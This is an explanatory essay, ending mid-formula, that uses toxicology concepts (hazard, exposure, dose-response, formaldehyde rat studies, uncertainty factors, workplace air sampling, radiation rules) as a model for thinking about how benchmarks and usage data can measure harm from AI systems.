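# Measured exposure and laboratory dose-response as models for assessing harm from AI

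## Hazard, exposure and dose, and their counterparts in AI

Several sciences study the harm that substances do to people. Toxicologists study how substances damage living things and how much damage a given amount does, mostly through laboratory experiments. Occupational hygienists measure how much of a substance workers take in on the job and look for ways to reduce it. Epidemiologists look for patterns of disease in human populations and try to find the causes. Regulators use all this research when they decide what people may breathe, eat or handle.

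People who assess harm from artificial intelligence have kinds of evidence roughly comparable to those used for chemicals. They can test a system before release, in something like a laboratory, or observe what happens once the public is using it. How far observation can replace testing depends on what each measures, and the vocabulary of chemical risk helps make that clear.

### The basic terms

The hazard of a paint stripper that gives off a toxic vapour is its capacity to cause harm, which it has whether or not anyone opens the tin. Exposure is contact between people and the hazard, measured by how much, how often and for how long. The dose is the amount a person receives, here the amount of vapour they breathe in. The response is the resulting harm, from a headache to lasting injury, and the dose-response relationship describes how the probability or severity of that harm changes with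 the dose. *Risk Assessment*, in the online textbook LibreTexts, defines risk as the probability of harm under specific conditions of exposure.

The same hazard can pose very different risks, depending on exposure. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) gives the example of a solvent that one person uses outdoors and another uses in a small, poorly ventilated room. The vapour becomes much more concentrated in the room, so the person indoors runs a much larger risk from the same solvent.

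### The four steps of 1983

The National Research Council advises the US government on science. Congress had asked for the study after a decade of quarrels over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, in which critics attacked the procedures for estimating risk as much as the decisions that came out of them. The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause a particular health effect at all. They use studies of people, animal experiments, quick laboratory tests such as tests for genetic mutation, and resemblances to molecules with known effects.
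2. Dose-response assessment. They estimate how the incidence of the effect changes with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment. They measure or estimate how intense, frequent and long the contact is, and how many people of what kind have it.
4. Risk characterisation. They combine the dose-response and exposure assessments to estimate how much harm occurs in the population, and describe the uncertainty in the result.

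Not every assessment goes through all four steps. A 1958 US law prohibited food additives that cause cancer, whatever the dose, so for those additives the Food and Drug Administration could stop at hazard identification. Most other decisions required more than that, and regulators had little evidence to use. The committee counted fewer than 30 agents with a definite link to human cancer and about 1,500 that reportedly caused cancer in animals. Researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances to see whether they cause cancer.

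The committee also separated risk assessment from risk management, which is deciding what to do about a risk in light of economic, social and political concerns. It did so mainly to protect the credibility of assessments. The committee thought that if the cost of regulating a chemical even appeared to have influenced the interpretation of the animal data, people could stop trusting the assessment, and the decision based on it might lose legitimacy too.

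The committee still wanted the same agency to carry out both activities. Assessors have to know which controls are under consideration before they can calculate the resulting exposures, and officials need to hear directly how uncertain the estimates are. The committee therefore rejected proposals to hand risk assessment to an outside body. It asked agencies instead to publish written assessments, state their assumptions, and submit the work to independent scientists. It also held that assessment was not pure science, because where data are missing, assessors must choose among several defensible assumptions, some more cautious than others.

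A National Academies committee concluded in 2009 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should keep the 1983 scheme, and the EPA still says its own framework reflects it.

### The sum behind a risk estimate

Risk characterisation comes down to one piece of arithmetic. For each level of dose, multiply the number of people who receive it by the probability of harm that the dose adds, then add up the results:

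$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{d} N(d)\,\bigl[p(d) - p(0)\bigr]$$

Here $N(d)$ is the number of people at dose $d$, $p(d)$ is the probability that one of them suffers the harm, and $p(0)$ is the probability for a similar person with no exposure. We subtract $p(0)$ because some people would get headaches even without exposure to paint stripper. Exposure assessment supplies $N(d)$, and dose-response assessment supplies the difference in brackets. Hazard identification establishes only that this difference is above zero at some dose.

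As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people use the stripper outdoors, at a dose that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, and 100 people use it in closed rooms, at a dose that adds a 1 in 50 chance. The outdoor users add 0.1 expected injuries to the sum, and the indoor users add 2. The indoor users are about 1% of all users but account for about 95% of the expected injuries, which an average over all users would hide.

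The formula handles one kind of harm at a time and treats everyone at a given dose alike. The committee was worried about the second simplification because pregnant women, the very young, the very old and people in poor health may be unusually susceptible. A person's other exposures can also change the risk. For example, asbestos and cigarette smoke together cause far more cancer than one would expect from the figures for each alone. An assessor can allow for these differences by splitting the sum by group, but only if someone has measured the probabilities for each group.

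### What benchmarks and usage data supply

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a user's message, or prompt. Chatbots run on language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks used to score an AI model. Deployment monitoring means measuring what an AI system does, and what follows, while people use it.

Suppose a benchmark contains a thousand requests for dangerous medical advice, and a model supplies the advice in 50 of them. The result shows that the model can do something harmful, which is mostly hazard identification. In toxicology, the response in a dose-response curve is an injury to somebody. The benchmark's 5% measures only how often the model produced dangerous text, so it isn't a point on such a curve.

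Usage data belong mostly to exposure assessment. A company's records can show how many people use a system, for how long, and in what share of conversations a stated behaviour occurs (its prevalence). This gives something like $N(d)$. Neither the benchmark nor the records give the difference in brackets, which is how much more likely a person who has read ten replies showing that behaviour is to come to harm than a similar person who has read none. Measuring that difference requires following people over time.

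The National Research Council listed "What is the proper unit of dose?" among the questions that exposure assessors must settle, and for AI the answer is in dispute. One reply with instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals might do all its harm at once, so the single message seems a sensible unit. For emotional dependence on a chatbot, minutes of use per day seem more natural. For flattery, the intensity of the behaviour may matter more than the number of messages or minutes. A figure for "dose" therefore means little unless its author states the unit.

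Two imaginary models that each receive 100 million messages a day illustrate the gap between a test score and the amount of harmful output. A failure here is a harmful reply to a hazardous prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are hazardous prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hazardous prompts a day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate on hazardous prompts | 10% | 1% |
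| Failures a day | 100 | 1,000 |

A benchmark that measured the failure rate correctly would rate B ten times safer than A. In use, B produces ten times as many failures because its users send hazardous prompts a hundred times as often. This could be because B is a companion app and A is a tool for programmers, rather than because B's users are more malicious. For a developer choosing where to add safeguards, the daily count of failures is clearly a better guide to the volume of harmful replies than the failure rate.

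It is still not a count of people harmed. B's 1,000 failures might reach 1,000 people once each or 20 people fifty times each, and the formula puts those at different dose levels. The probabilities of harm could also reverse the ranking again. Suppose each failure reaches a different person. If A's failures mostly reach people in acute distress and add a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm, while B's mostly reach curious people and add a 1 in 10,000 chance, then A causes 0.2 expected cases a day and B causes 0.1. Both probabilities are made up, and refining the table would not produce real ones.

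### Comparisons between AI and toxic substances

Miranda Bogen, who writes on AI policy, develops the comparison at length in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds used in raincoats and food packaging that ended up in water supplies and human blood. Bogen recounts that around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

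Bogen expects some AI harms to accumulate in the same way, unnoticed and at low doses. In her example of hiring software, an automated rejection is easy to observe, but a system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower can do just as much damage over time without any single decision looking wrong. As with many chemicals, it may be impossible to identify which individuals the exposure harmed. Bogen supports this forecast by analogy and offers no measured dose-response curve for any AI system. Part of her complaint is that the science of measuring such harms is immature.

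Bogen is firmer about the line between assessing a risk and managing it. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, she writes, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of test settled the conclusion in advance. She sees the same danger in radiation policy, where a US executive order of May 2025, citing no new evidence, told the nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption about low doses. She writes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". The same problem arises in the two-model example, where A's developer would prefer to publish the daily count and B's developer would prefer to publish the failure rate.

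Bogen also takes critics of risk assessment seriously. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought it tried to be precise about something that cannot be made precise, and in Bogen's reading he feared that increasingly precise numbers would become a constant excuse for delay. The same criticism could be made of anyone who insists on a full dose-response curve before acting on AI.

Bogen gives two differences between regulating AI and regulating chemicals or radiation. First, the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor tweak can change how safe one is. Second, because many AI systems produce and summarise information, restricting them raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not. The first difference is perhaps overstated as to number, since the National Research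 Council put the number of chemicals in commercial use at more than 70,000. The difference in stability is more serious. A solvent does not change during a ten-year study, so its dose-response curve still applies at the end, but a dose-response relationship measured on one version of a chatbot may not hold for the version that has replaced it by then.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, addresses the same mismatch of speed. It opens with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017. A London coroner attributed her death partly to "the negative effects of online content", at a time when scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm. According to the University of Cambridge's account of their work, Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund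 safety research, leaving it to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to fund the research.

Orben and Matias propose, among other remedies, a public registry of harms, modelled on schemes through which people report polluted waterways or car crashes. They would also add information about AI and other technologies to existing records, such as mortality registers. In the 1983 scheme, this would mainly help with hazard identification, by revealing kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for. But it would miss many harms that people don't know they have suffered. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, a piece about the same proposals, describes people who pay more than others for the same service and never find out. They would not know to report it, and neither would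 the candidates whom Bogen's hiring software ranks a little too low.

The other remedy, "minimum viable evidence", changes how much proof of harm researchers and policymakers need before they start testing ways to prevent it. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the threshold, and they would lower it for a company that obstructs independent research and keeps its own safety tests secret. This is risk management in the 1983 sense. The lower threshold gives the company a reason to open its records, even though secrecy does not make its product more dangerous.

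Orben and Matias's proposal to test remedies alongside the search for evidence of harm could also improve risk assessment. Suppose a company shortened chatbot sessions for a random half of its users, and fewer people came to harm in that half than in the other. The trial would have tested a safeguard and measured part of a dose-response relationship, with minutes of use as the dose.

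## Laboratory toxicology: how a dose-response relationship is derived

A trial that shortened some people's chatbot sessions would vary the dose in people directly. Toxicologists can rarely do that with a suspected poison, so they vary the dose in animals and then infer what the result means for humans, which takes much more judgement than varying the dose.

### The animal study

Formaldehyde is a gas released by the resins in plywood and similar materials. In *Carcinogenicity of formaldehyde in rats and mice after long-term inhalation exposure*, Kerns and colleagues (1983) tested whether breathing it causes cancer. They divided rats into four groups of about 240, half of them male, and exposed each group to a different concentration of formaldehyde in air: 0, 2.0, 5.6 or 14.3 parts per million (ppm). The rats breathed this air six hours a day, five days a week, for up to two years. The survivors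 then spent up to six months in clean air.

The rats at 0 ppm are the controls, and they supply $p(0)$, the probability of harm without exposure. All the rats were of one strain and almost the same age, and the experimenters decided which dose each received. A large difference in tumours between the groups is therefore very hard to attribute to anything except formaldehyde.

The World Health Organization's cancer research agency gives the number of rats with squamous-cell carcinoma, a cancer of the nasal lining, in a monograph, IARC (2006). With males and females combined, the counts are:

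| Formaldehyde in the air | Rats examined | Rats with carcinoma | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ppm | 232 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.0 ppm | 236 | 0 | 0% |
| 5.6 ppm | 235 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 14.3 ppm | 232 | 103 | 44% |

Between the middle and top doses, the concentration increases about 2.5-fold, while the share of rats with tumours increases about 50-fold.

The length of the study also affected the result. An interim report, *Induction of squamous cell carcinomas of the rat nasal cavity* (1980), covers the first 18 months, when 36 rats at the top dose had tumours and none at the lower doses did. If the experiment had ended then, the middle dose would have looked harmless. Even the final 44% probably underestimates lifetime risk, because the team killed some rats for examination after only 6 or 12 months, before most tumours had time to grow.

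### No-effect levels and benchmark doses

The older way to use such a table is to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which harm is no more common than among the controls. This experiment gives a NOAEL of 2.0 ppm for carcinomas but none for milder damage, since Kerns and colleagues found inflammation and abnormal cells in the noses of rats at every dose above zero. According to *Re-evaluation of the WHO (2010) formaldehyde indoor air quality guideline*, the World Health Organization took 2 ppm as the no-effect level for carcinomas and, from other experiments, 1 ppm for damage to the nasal lining.

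A NOAEL can only be one of the doses tested, and a small study tends to produce a higher one because it is worse at detecting harm. IARC describes an experiment with 32 male rats in each group. At 0.3 ppm, four rats developed overgrown, abnormal nasal lining, while none of the controls did. That difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly produce it, so 0.3 ppm could be taken as a no-effect level even though one rat in eight had the damage. Larger groups reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If the true cancer risk at 2.0 ppm were 1.3%, a group of 236 rats would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no tumours.

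Toxicologists therefore often prefer the benchmark dose, which uses the results from all the groups. They choose a size of effect, such as tumours in an extra 10% of animals, fit a curve to the counts, and read off the dose at which the curve reaches that effect. One common choice is the Weibull curve. With no tumours among the controls, it is:

$$p(d) = 1 - e^{-b d^{k}}$$

Here $b$ sets the height of the curve and $k$ sets how sharply it bends. With $k = 1$ the curve is nearly straight at low doses. Fitting the curve to the 1983 counts gives $k \approx 4.5$ and $b \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, with $d$ in ppm. The fitted curve reaches 10% at about 9.8 ppm, which is the benchmark dose.

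Another batch of rats would have given somewhat different counts, so toxicologists use the lower confidence bound instead of 9.8 ppm itself. This bound is the lowest benchmark dose reasonably compatible with the counts. For these data, the one-sided 95% bound is about 8.75 ppm. A smaller experiment would usually have a wider margin of error and so a lower bound. Poor data therefore lead to a stricter limit, whereas with a NOAEL they tend to lead to a laxer one.

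A later experiment provides a check on the curve. IARC reports that researchers in 1996 exposed male rats of the same strain to five concentrations and found carcinomas in 1% of them at 6 ppm, 22% at 10 ppm and 47% at 15 ppm. The curve fitted to the 1983 counts predicts about 1%, 11% and 51%. It is accurate near the doses that Kerns and colleagues tested, but at 10 ppm, between those doses, it predicts only half the observed risk. That estimate was an interpolation with data on both sides, whereas below 2 ppm there are no observed tumours to constrain the curve.

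### Uncertainty factors

Assessors set a human limit by dividing the NOAEL from an animal study, or the lower bound on the benchmark dose, by uncertainty factors. Two factors of ten are customary. The first allows for differences between species, because people may absorb a substance faster than rats do, clear it more slowly, or have tissues that react more strongly to it. The second allows for differences among people, who vary far more than healthy, closely related laboratory rats. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954. Assessors may add further factors if the study was short, important kinds of study are missing, or even the lowest dose did harm.

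With the 1 ppm no-effect level for nasal damage, the calculation is:

$$\frac{1\ \text{ppm}}{10 \times 10} = 0.01\ \text{ppm}$$

An assessor with only the 1983 experiment would have to start from 2.0 ppm, a dose that caused damage, and would normally divide by a further ten. The limit would then be 0.002 ppm, five times stricter. A real assessment would also consider how to convert six hours a day into continuous exposure, which isn't straightforward for a gas whose concentration may matter more than the total amount inhaled.

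The tenfold factors for species differences and human variation are conventions, and evidence on a particular substance can support or contradict them. *Quantitative cancer risk estimation for formaldehyde* puts the risk at least ten times lower for rhesus monkeys than for rats breathing the same air. If people resemble monkeys in this respect, the species factor corrects in the wrong direction. The factor for human variation looks more reasonable. In an experiment that IARC describes, researchers injured the nasal lining of some rats before exposing them to 10 ppm for 28 months. Nasal tumours developed in 17 of 58 injured rats and 1 of 26 uninjured ones. The injury seems to have raised the risk about eightfold, though that ratio is very rough because the comparison group had only one tumour.

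### Risk below the tested doses

For substances that cause cancer, regulators often assume that no dose is safe. They then estimate the risk at the doses people receive and decide how much risk to accept. The estimate requires a model of the risk at doses lower than those tested.

The linear no-threshold model assumes that risk is proportional to dose down to zero. A threshold model assumes no added risk below some dose. A sublinear curve, like the one fitted above, has no threshold, but the risk falls much faster than the dose. Some scientists argue for hormesis, in which a low dose is beneficial. The table applies three of these models to the 1983 rat data and extends them to 0.1 ppm, a twentieth of the lowest dose tested.

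| Model | Expected tumours at 2.0 ppm | Expected tumours at 5.6 ppm | Cancer risk at 0.1 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from zero to the top dose | 15 | 41 | 1 in 320 |
| Straight line from zero to the middle dose | 0.7 | 2 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Fitted Weibull curve | 0.02 | 2 | 1 in 9 billion |
| Threshold just above 2.0 ppm | 0 | 2 | None |
| Observed | 0 | 2 | Nobody measured it |

The counts rule out the first line, which predicts 15 tumours where there were none. The other three models all fit the lower doses well, but at 0.1 ppm the line from the middle dose predicts more than a million times the risk that the Weibull curve does.

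Testing more rats would not settle the matter. If the risk at 0.1 ppm were 1 in 6,600, an experiment would need about 20,000 rats at that dose for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tumour. Distinguishing the Weibull curve from the threshold in the same way would take about 27 billion rats. This is an easy case, because unexposed rats hardly ever get this cancer. With a common cancer, researchers would have to detect a few extra cases among many that would have occurred anyway.

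According to the *Re-evaluation* article, formaldehyde causes cancer in rats largely by damaging cells in the nose, which then multiply to repair the tissue. Concentrations too low to damage cells should therefore carry far less risk, or perhaps none. *Identifying an indoor air exposure limit for formaldehyde* adds that tumours appeared only at 6 ppm and above, concentrations far too irritating for people to tolerate. This is a good reason not to estimate the risk at lower doses by drawing a straight line from the top dose, but it is weaker evidence that the risk at 0.1 ppm is zero. EPA analysts examined a biological model of how cells pass through two stages on the way to cancer, and found its results extremely sensitive to how fast partly transformed cells divide and die, which nobody had measured.

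Finkel and Gray (2021), in *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand*, argue that much of the dispute over thresholds does not affect decisions. Regulators often propose to cut exposure to somewhere between a fifth and a hundredth of the lowest level at which studies have detected harm. If a threshold exists but lies far below the proposed level, the cut has the same benefit as it would if there were no threshold. Finkel and Gray also think it would be quite a coincidence if thresholds commonly fell just at the exposures where studies become too small to detect harm, since the size of a study depends largely on its budget.

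Their argument is weaker for formaldehyde. The proposed threshold is around 1 or 2 ppm, far above the level in ordinary indoor air. Whether the gas in people's homes adds to their risk of cancer at all therefore depends on whether the threshold exists.

### The dispute over radiation limits and chemical assessments

US radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model. The main evidence for the model comes from atomic bomb survivors, many of whom received much higher doses than nuclear workers do. The May 2025 executive order that Bogen criticises declared that the model lacked a "sound scientific basis". It directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, to consider fixed limits instead, but did not require the Commission to adopt them.

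The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The proposal keeps the linear model because the Commission found no accepted alternative ready for use in regulation. The Commission also found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. One review it cites concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (a unit of radiation dose), while the limit for workers is 5 rem a year.

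Low doses are as hard to study in people as in rats. The limit for members of the public is 100 millirem (0.1 rem) a year above natural background. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports the Commission's calculation that receiving this much every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Researchers would need to follow roughly 200,000 exposed people and 200,000 otherwise identical unexposed people until death to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. However, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the largest studies of radiation workers so far support a linear relationship for some types of cancer even at low doses.

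The Commission did propose to drop a different rule, that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The 100-millirem limit would stay, but an operator whose emissions gave the public less than 25 millirem a year would not have to reduce them further. The present objective for radioactive wastewater from power plants is 3 millirem. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had been driving doses as low as possible and that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, was not convinced that public doses would stay low without pressure to reduce them. In July, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Commission expected to finalise its regulations in the coming months.

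In the terms of the 1983 scheme, the Commission changed its risk management but left its risk assessment almost unchanged, which is legitimate for a regulator to do. This makes it easier to see that Caffrey and Bahadori disagree about how hard operators should work to remove a risk that is probably real but too small to measure.

The EPA's assessments are in dispute. Since 1985 its central Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) programme has produced hazard and dose-response values for chemicals, which the agency's regulatory offices and many states use in setting limits. In an April 2026 memo, EPA's *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), deputy administrator David Fotouhi told the regulatory offices to review their reliance on IRIS. He noted that Congress never authorised the programme in statute. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift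 Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026) reports that Fotouhi also cited complaints that cautious assumptions had inflated the risks, and that he gave the regulatory offices a larger part in future assessments.

Two months earlier, the head of the chemical industry's US trade association had gone further, calling for an end to IRIS "once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). Chris Frey, who ran the EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that decisions would now dictate the science. The EPA replied, in a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *'FAKE NEWS': EPA Sets the Record Straight*, that it was "100% false" to suggest the memo let anyone ignore a regulation. Frey and the EPA can both be right, because the memo repeals no limit but gives anyone who wants a looser one an official reason to challenge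 the toxicity value behind it. ProPublica, which obtained the memo, reported that environmental scientists feared such challenges could extend to the limits on arsenic in drinking water and lead in paint.

The same dispute extends to formaldehyde. The 2024 IRIS assessment used a straight line to estimate cancer risk at low doses. In December 2025 the EPA issued a draft that would replace the line with a threshold, reasoning that air clean enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a separate proposed rule that would weaken the methods behind the formaldehyde and asbestos regulations. The 1983 rat data cannot show whether the line or the threshold is right, so the choice depends heavily on how cautious the agency wants to be.

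### How well animal results predict harm to people

The best-known comparison of drug toxicity in animals and people is *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (2000), by Harry Olson and colleagues. They surveyed 12 drug companies about 150 compounds that had proved toxic in people during clinical development, causing 221 kinds of toxic effect. For 71% of the effects, animal studies had shown harm in the same organ or system. Rodent studies alone had predicted 43%, and studies in other animals, mostly dogs and monkeys, had predicted 63%.

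Olson and colleagues' choice of compounds limits what the 71% means. Every compound in the survey had harmed people, so the survey cannot measure how often animals react badly to something that people tolerate. Companies also tend to abandon drugs that look dangerous in animals before anyone takes them, so the count leaves out many animal results that were probably correct. And drug companies test at doses related to a planned treatment, in patients whom doctors are watching, so there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage for an industrial gas and a cancer that takes decades to appear.

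Even rodent species respond differently to formaldehyde. At the top dose, Kerns and colleagues found carcinomas in 103 rats and only 2 mice. IARC describes a study that exposed 88 hamsters to 10 ppm for life and found no tumours in the nose or airways. Finkel and Gray cite the risk analyst John Evans's point that mice resemble rats more than people do.

The human evidence is also disputed. IARC classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in its 2006 monograph, chiefly because of cancers of the upper throat among exposed workers. In 2012, a European Union committee reviewed studies of about 50,000 workers. According to *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens*, the committee found support for a causal link at only one factory, and noted that three of the workers with cancer there had spent very little time in jobs with formaldehyde. The rat experiment leaves much less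 doubt about cause, because the experimenters controlled each rat's exposure.

That control and its timing are the great advantages of laboratory toxicology. A company can test a new solvent on rats before any worker handles it, and two years of rat experiments can reveal a cancer that might take decades to appear in people.

The same control excludes much of what happens in ordinary life. People rarely breathe one chemical at a time. Ten chemicals make 45 possible pairs, each of which can be tested at many combinations of doses, and testing even one pair is laborious. In one experiment that IARC describes, researchers used six groups of about 100 rats to study formaldehyde together with hydrogen chloride. Carcinomas developed in 38 rats that breathed formaldehyde alone and in none that breathed hydrogen chloride alone. Among rats that breathed both gases, carcinomas developed in 45 when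 the researchers mixed the gases before diluting them and in 27 when they did not.

An animal experiment also cannot show what dose people receive. The experimenters chose the concentration of formaldehyde the rats breathed and held it steady. A worker in a plywood factory might breathe very little formaldehyde for most of a shift and a great deal during ten minutes beside a hot press, while a colleague across the room might breathe hardly any. Measuring their doses requires measuring the air each of them breathes.

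## Workplace sampling: measuring the dose workers receive

To measure the concentration of a substance in the air a worker breathes, an occupational hygienist clips a small sampler to the worker's clothing near the nose and mouth, an area called the breathing zone. In a common design, a battery-powered pump on the worker's belt draws air through a filter or a tube of absorbent material for the whole shift. A laboratory measures how much of the substance the sampler collected, and the hygienist divides that amount by the volume of air drawn through it to get the concentration. This method is called personal sampling, and almost all occupational exposure limits apply to concentrations measured this way.

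The sampler has to travel with the worker because a fixed monitor's reading can differ greatly from what the worker breathes. In the plywood factory, suppose the air beside the hot press contains 3 ppm of formaldehyde and the air everywhere else contains 0.05 ppm. A worker who spends ten minutes of an eight-hour shift beside the press breathes an average of 0.11 ppm. A fixed monitor on the far wall would show less than half that average, and one on the press would show 27 times that average. The wall monitor would be right for a colleague who never goes near the press, but nobody could know that without following both workers. Fixed monitors are still useful for finding leaks and checking ventilation.

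Most limits apply to an eight-hour average. The standard calculation, given in BOHS's *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2011), is to multiply each concentration by its duration, add up the results, and divide by eight hours, however long the shift was:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{c_1 t_1 + c_2 t_2 + \dots}{8\ \text{hours}}$$

Twelve hours at 1 ppm therefore count as an eight-hour average of 1.5 ppm. The British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) wrote the guide with its Dutch counterpart and updated it in 2022. An average hides short peaks, and an irritant gas can cause harm within minutes, so some substances also have a short-term limit, usually on the 15-minute average.

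The sampler measures exposure, but the dose also depends on how hard the worker breathes, whether a mask filters the air, and how much of the substance passes through the skin.

### Variation from shift to shift

Exposure varies even when the job stays the same. In a BOHS example of 26 cotton dust measurements from a mill's weaving sheds, most were fairly low, but one or two were several times the most common value. Such high readings can occur without any fault in the ventilation, because many things affect exposure, such as how much dust a machine releases and how close the worker stands, and occasionally they are all unfavourable on the same day.

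Measurements like these usually fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe it. The geometric mean (GM) is the middle value, with half of all shifts above it and half below. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) describes the spread as a multiple. With a GSD of 2, about two-thirds of shifts fall between half the geometric mean and twice the geometric mean. The 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of shifts exceed, is:

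$$P_{95} = \text{GM} \times \text{GSD}^{1.645}$$

The spread of exposures matters as much as their geometric mean. The table compares two imaginary workplaces with the same limit, 100, and the same geometric mean, 25.

| | GSD of 2 | GSD of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of all shifts | 32 | 46 |
| 95th percentile | 78 | 152 |
| Share of shifts above the limit | 2.3% | 10% |
| Chance that ten samples include at least one above the limit | 21% | 66% |

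On a typical day these workplaces would look the same. A hygienist who took ten samples and only counted the results above the limit could not reliably tell them apart either. The better workplace would have at least one result above the limit about a fifth of the time, and the worse one would have none about a third of the time.

Fitting a curve makes better use of the data, because even low results help to estimate the spread. It still requires a fair number of samples, because a small sample can give a good idea of ordinary exposure but almost no idea of how bad the worst days are. From the 26 cotton dust measurements, BOHS estimated a 95th percentile of 1.38 mg per cubic metre and was 95% confident that the true figure was below 1.98. With seven of the 26, chosen at random, the estimate rose to 1.77 and the upper bound to 6.9, while the estimated average hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.63.

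The right figure depends on the harm. For a disease caused by years of accumulated dust, it is arguably the long-term average, as BOHS acknowledges. Hygienists mostly test the 95th percentile because the law usually defines a limit as a level that no worker's exposure may exceed on any shift. No employer can prove compliance with such a limit when exposures follow a lognormal distribution, which has no maximum. BOHS also points out that an absolute limit discourages measurement, since an employer with two results below the limit has an incentive to stop before getting one above it.

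### From the most exposed worker to the group

In 1977 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health published a sampling manual in which the hygienist takes a few measurements on the workers who seem to have the highest exposure. If their exposure is below the limit, everyone else's should be too.

Burdorf and van Tongeren (2003), in *Variability in Workplace Exposures and the Design of Efficient Measurement*, describe how this strategy lost favour. Critics objected that a few measurements could support a decision only if a worker's exposure was roughly constant. Hygienists also could not reliably tell in advance who had the highest exposure. They therefore began to divide the workforce into similar exposure groups, whose members do the same work in the same place, and to measure a sample of each group.

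This assumes that people who do the same work have similar exposures. Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport (1993), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Within- and Between-Worker Components of Occupational Exposure*, tested the assumption with a database of 19,845 measurements, mostly from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Every worker had worn a sampler, or in a few studies a skin pad, at least twice, so the researchers could separate differences between workers from differences between one worker's shifts. They grouped workers by job title and factory and dropped groups with too little usable data, which left 165 groups with 1,574 workers and 13,945 measurements.

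For each group, Kromhout and colleagues estimated the range that would contain 95% of the workers' average exposures. The top of this range was at most twice the bottom in only 42 groups (25%). It was more than ten times the bottom in almost 30% of groups, and more than fifty times in 10%. Exposure generally varied more between one worker's shifts than between workers' averages. In a typical group, the top of the range containing 95% of a worker's shifts was about fifteen times the bottom.

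Knowing more about the workplace helped only a little. Whether people worked indoors and whether the process ran continuously explained 41% of the variation among groups in how much exposure changed from day to day. The type of process explained only 13% of the variation in how much workers differed from one another, perhaps because two people at the same machine can have different habits. The typical range between workers was almost sixfold where hygienists had chosen them at random and about threefold in the other groups, which suggests that choosing workers by judgment hides some of the differences between them.

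About three-quarters of the measurements came from the chemical industry, and the researchers had carried out or supervised most of the studies themselves, so the data are not a random sample of industry. Job title is also a crude way to group workers, and BOHS now considers it almost certainly insufficient. More careful grouping would probably reduce the differences, but finding out by how much would require measuring individuals repeatedly. Grouping people by the AI system they use calls for the same caution, because they have much less in common than the operators of a single machine.

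### The British–Dutch test

Hans Kromhout later co-chaired the working group behind the BOHS guide, and its test checks for differences within a group instead of assuming that there are none. It has five steps:

1. Divide the workforce into similar exposure groups, according to materials, processes and ways of working.
2. Take three full-shift personal samples from randomly chosen members of a group. If all three are below a tenth of the limit, assume that the group complies and stop. If any valid result, now or later, is above the limit, the group fails.
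3. Otherwise take at least six more samples, with at least two from each worker measured. Use all nine or more to test, with 70% confidence, whether fewer than 5% of the group's exposures are above the limit.
4. Calculate how much of the total variation comes from differences between workers. If it is less than 20%, stop.
5. If it is 20% or more, check individuals. More than 80% of the group's members should each be above the limit on fewer than 5% of their shifts.

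The third step uses a single number, $U$, which measures how far the geometric mean is below the limit in units of the spread:

$$U = \frac{\log(\text{limit}) - \log(\text{GM})}{\log(\text{GSD})}$$

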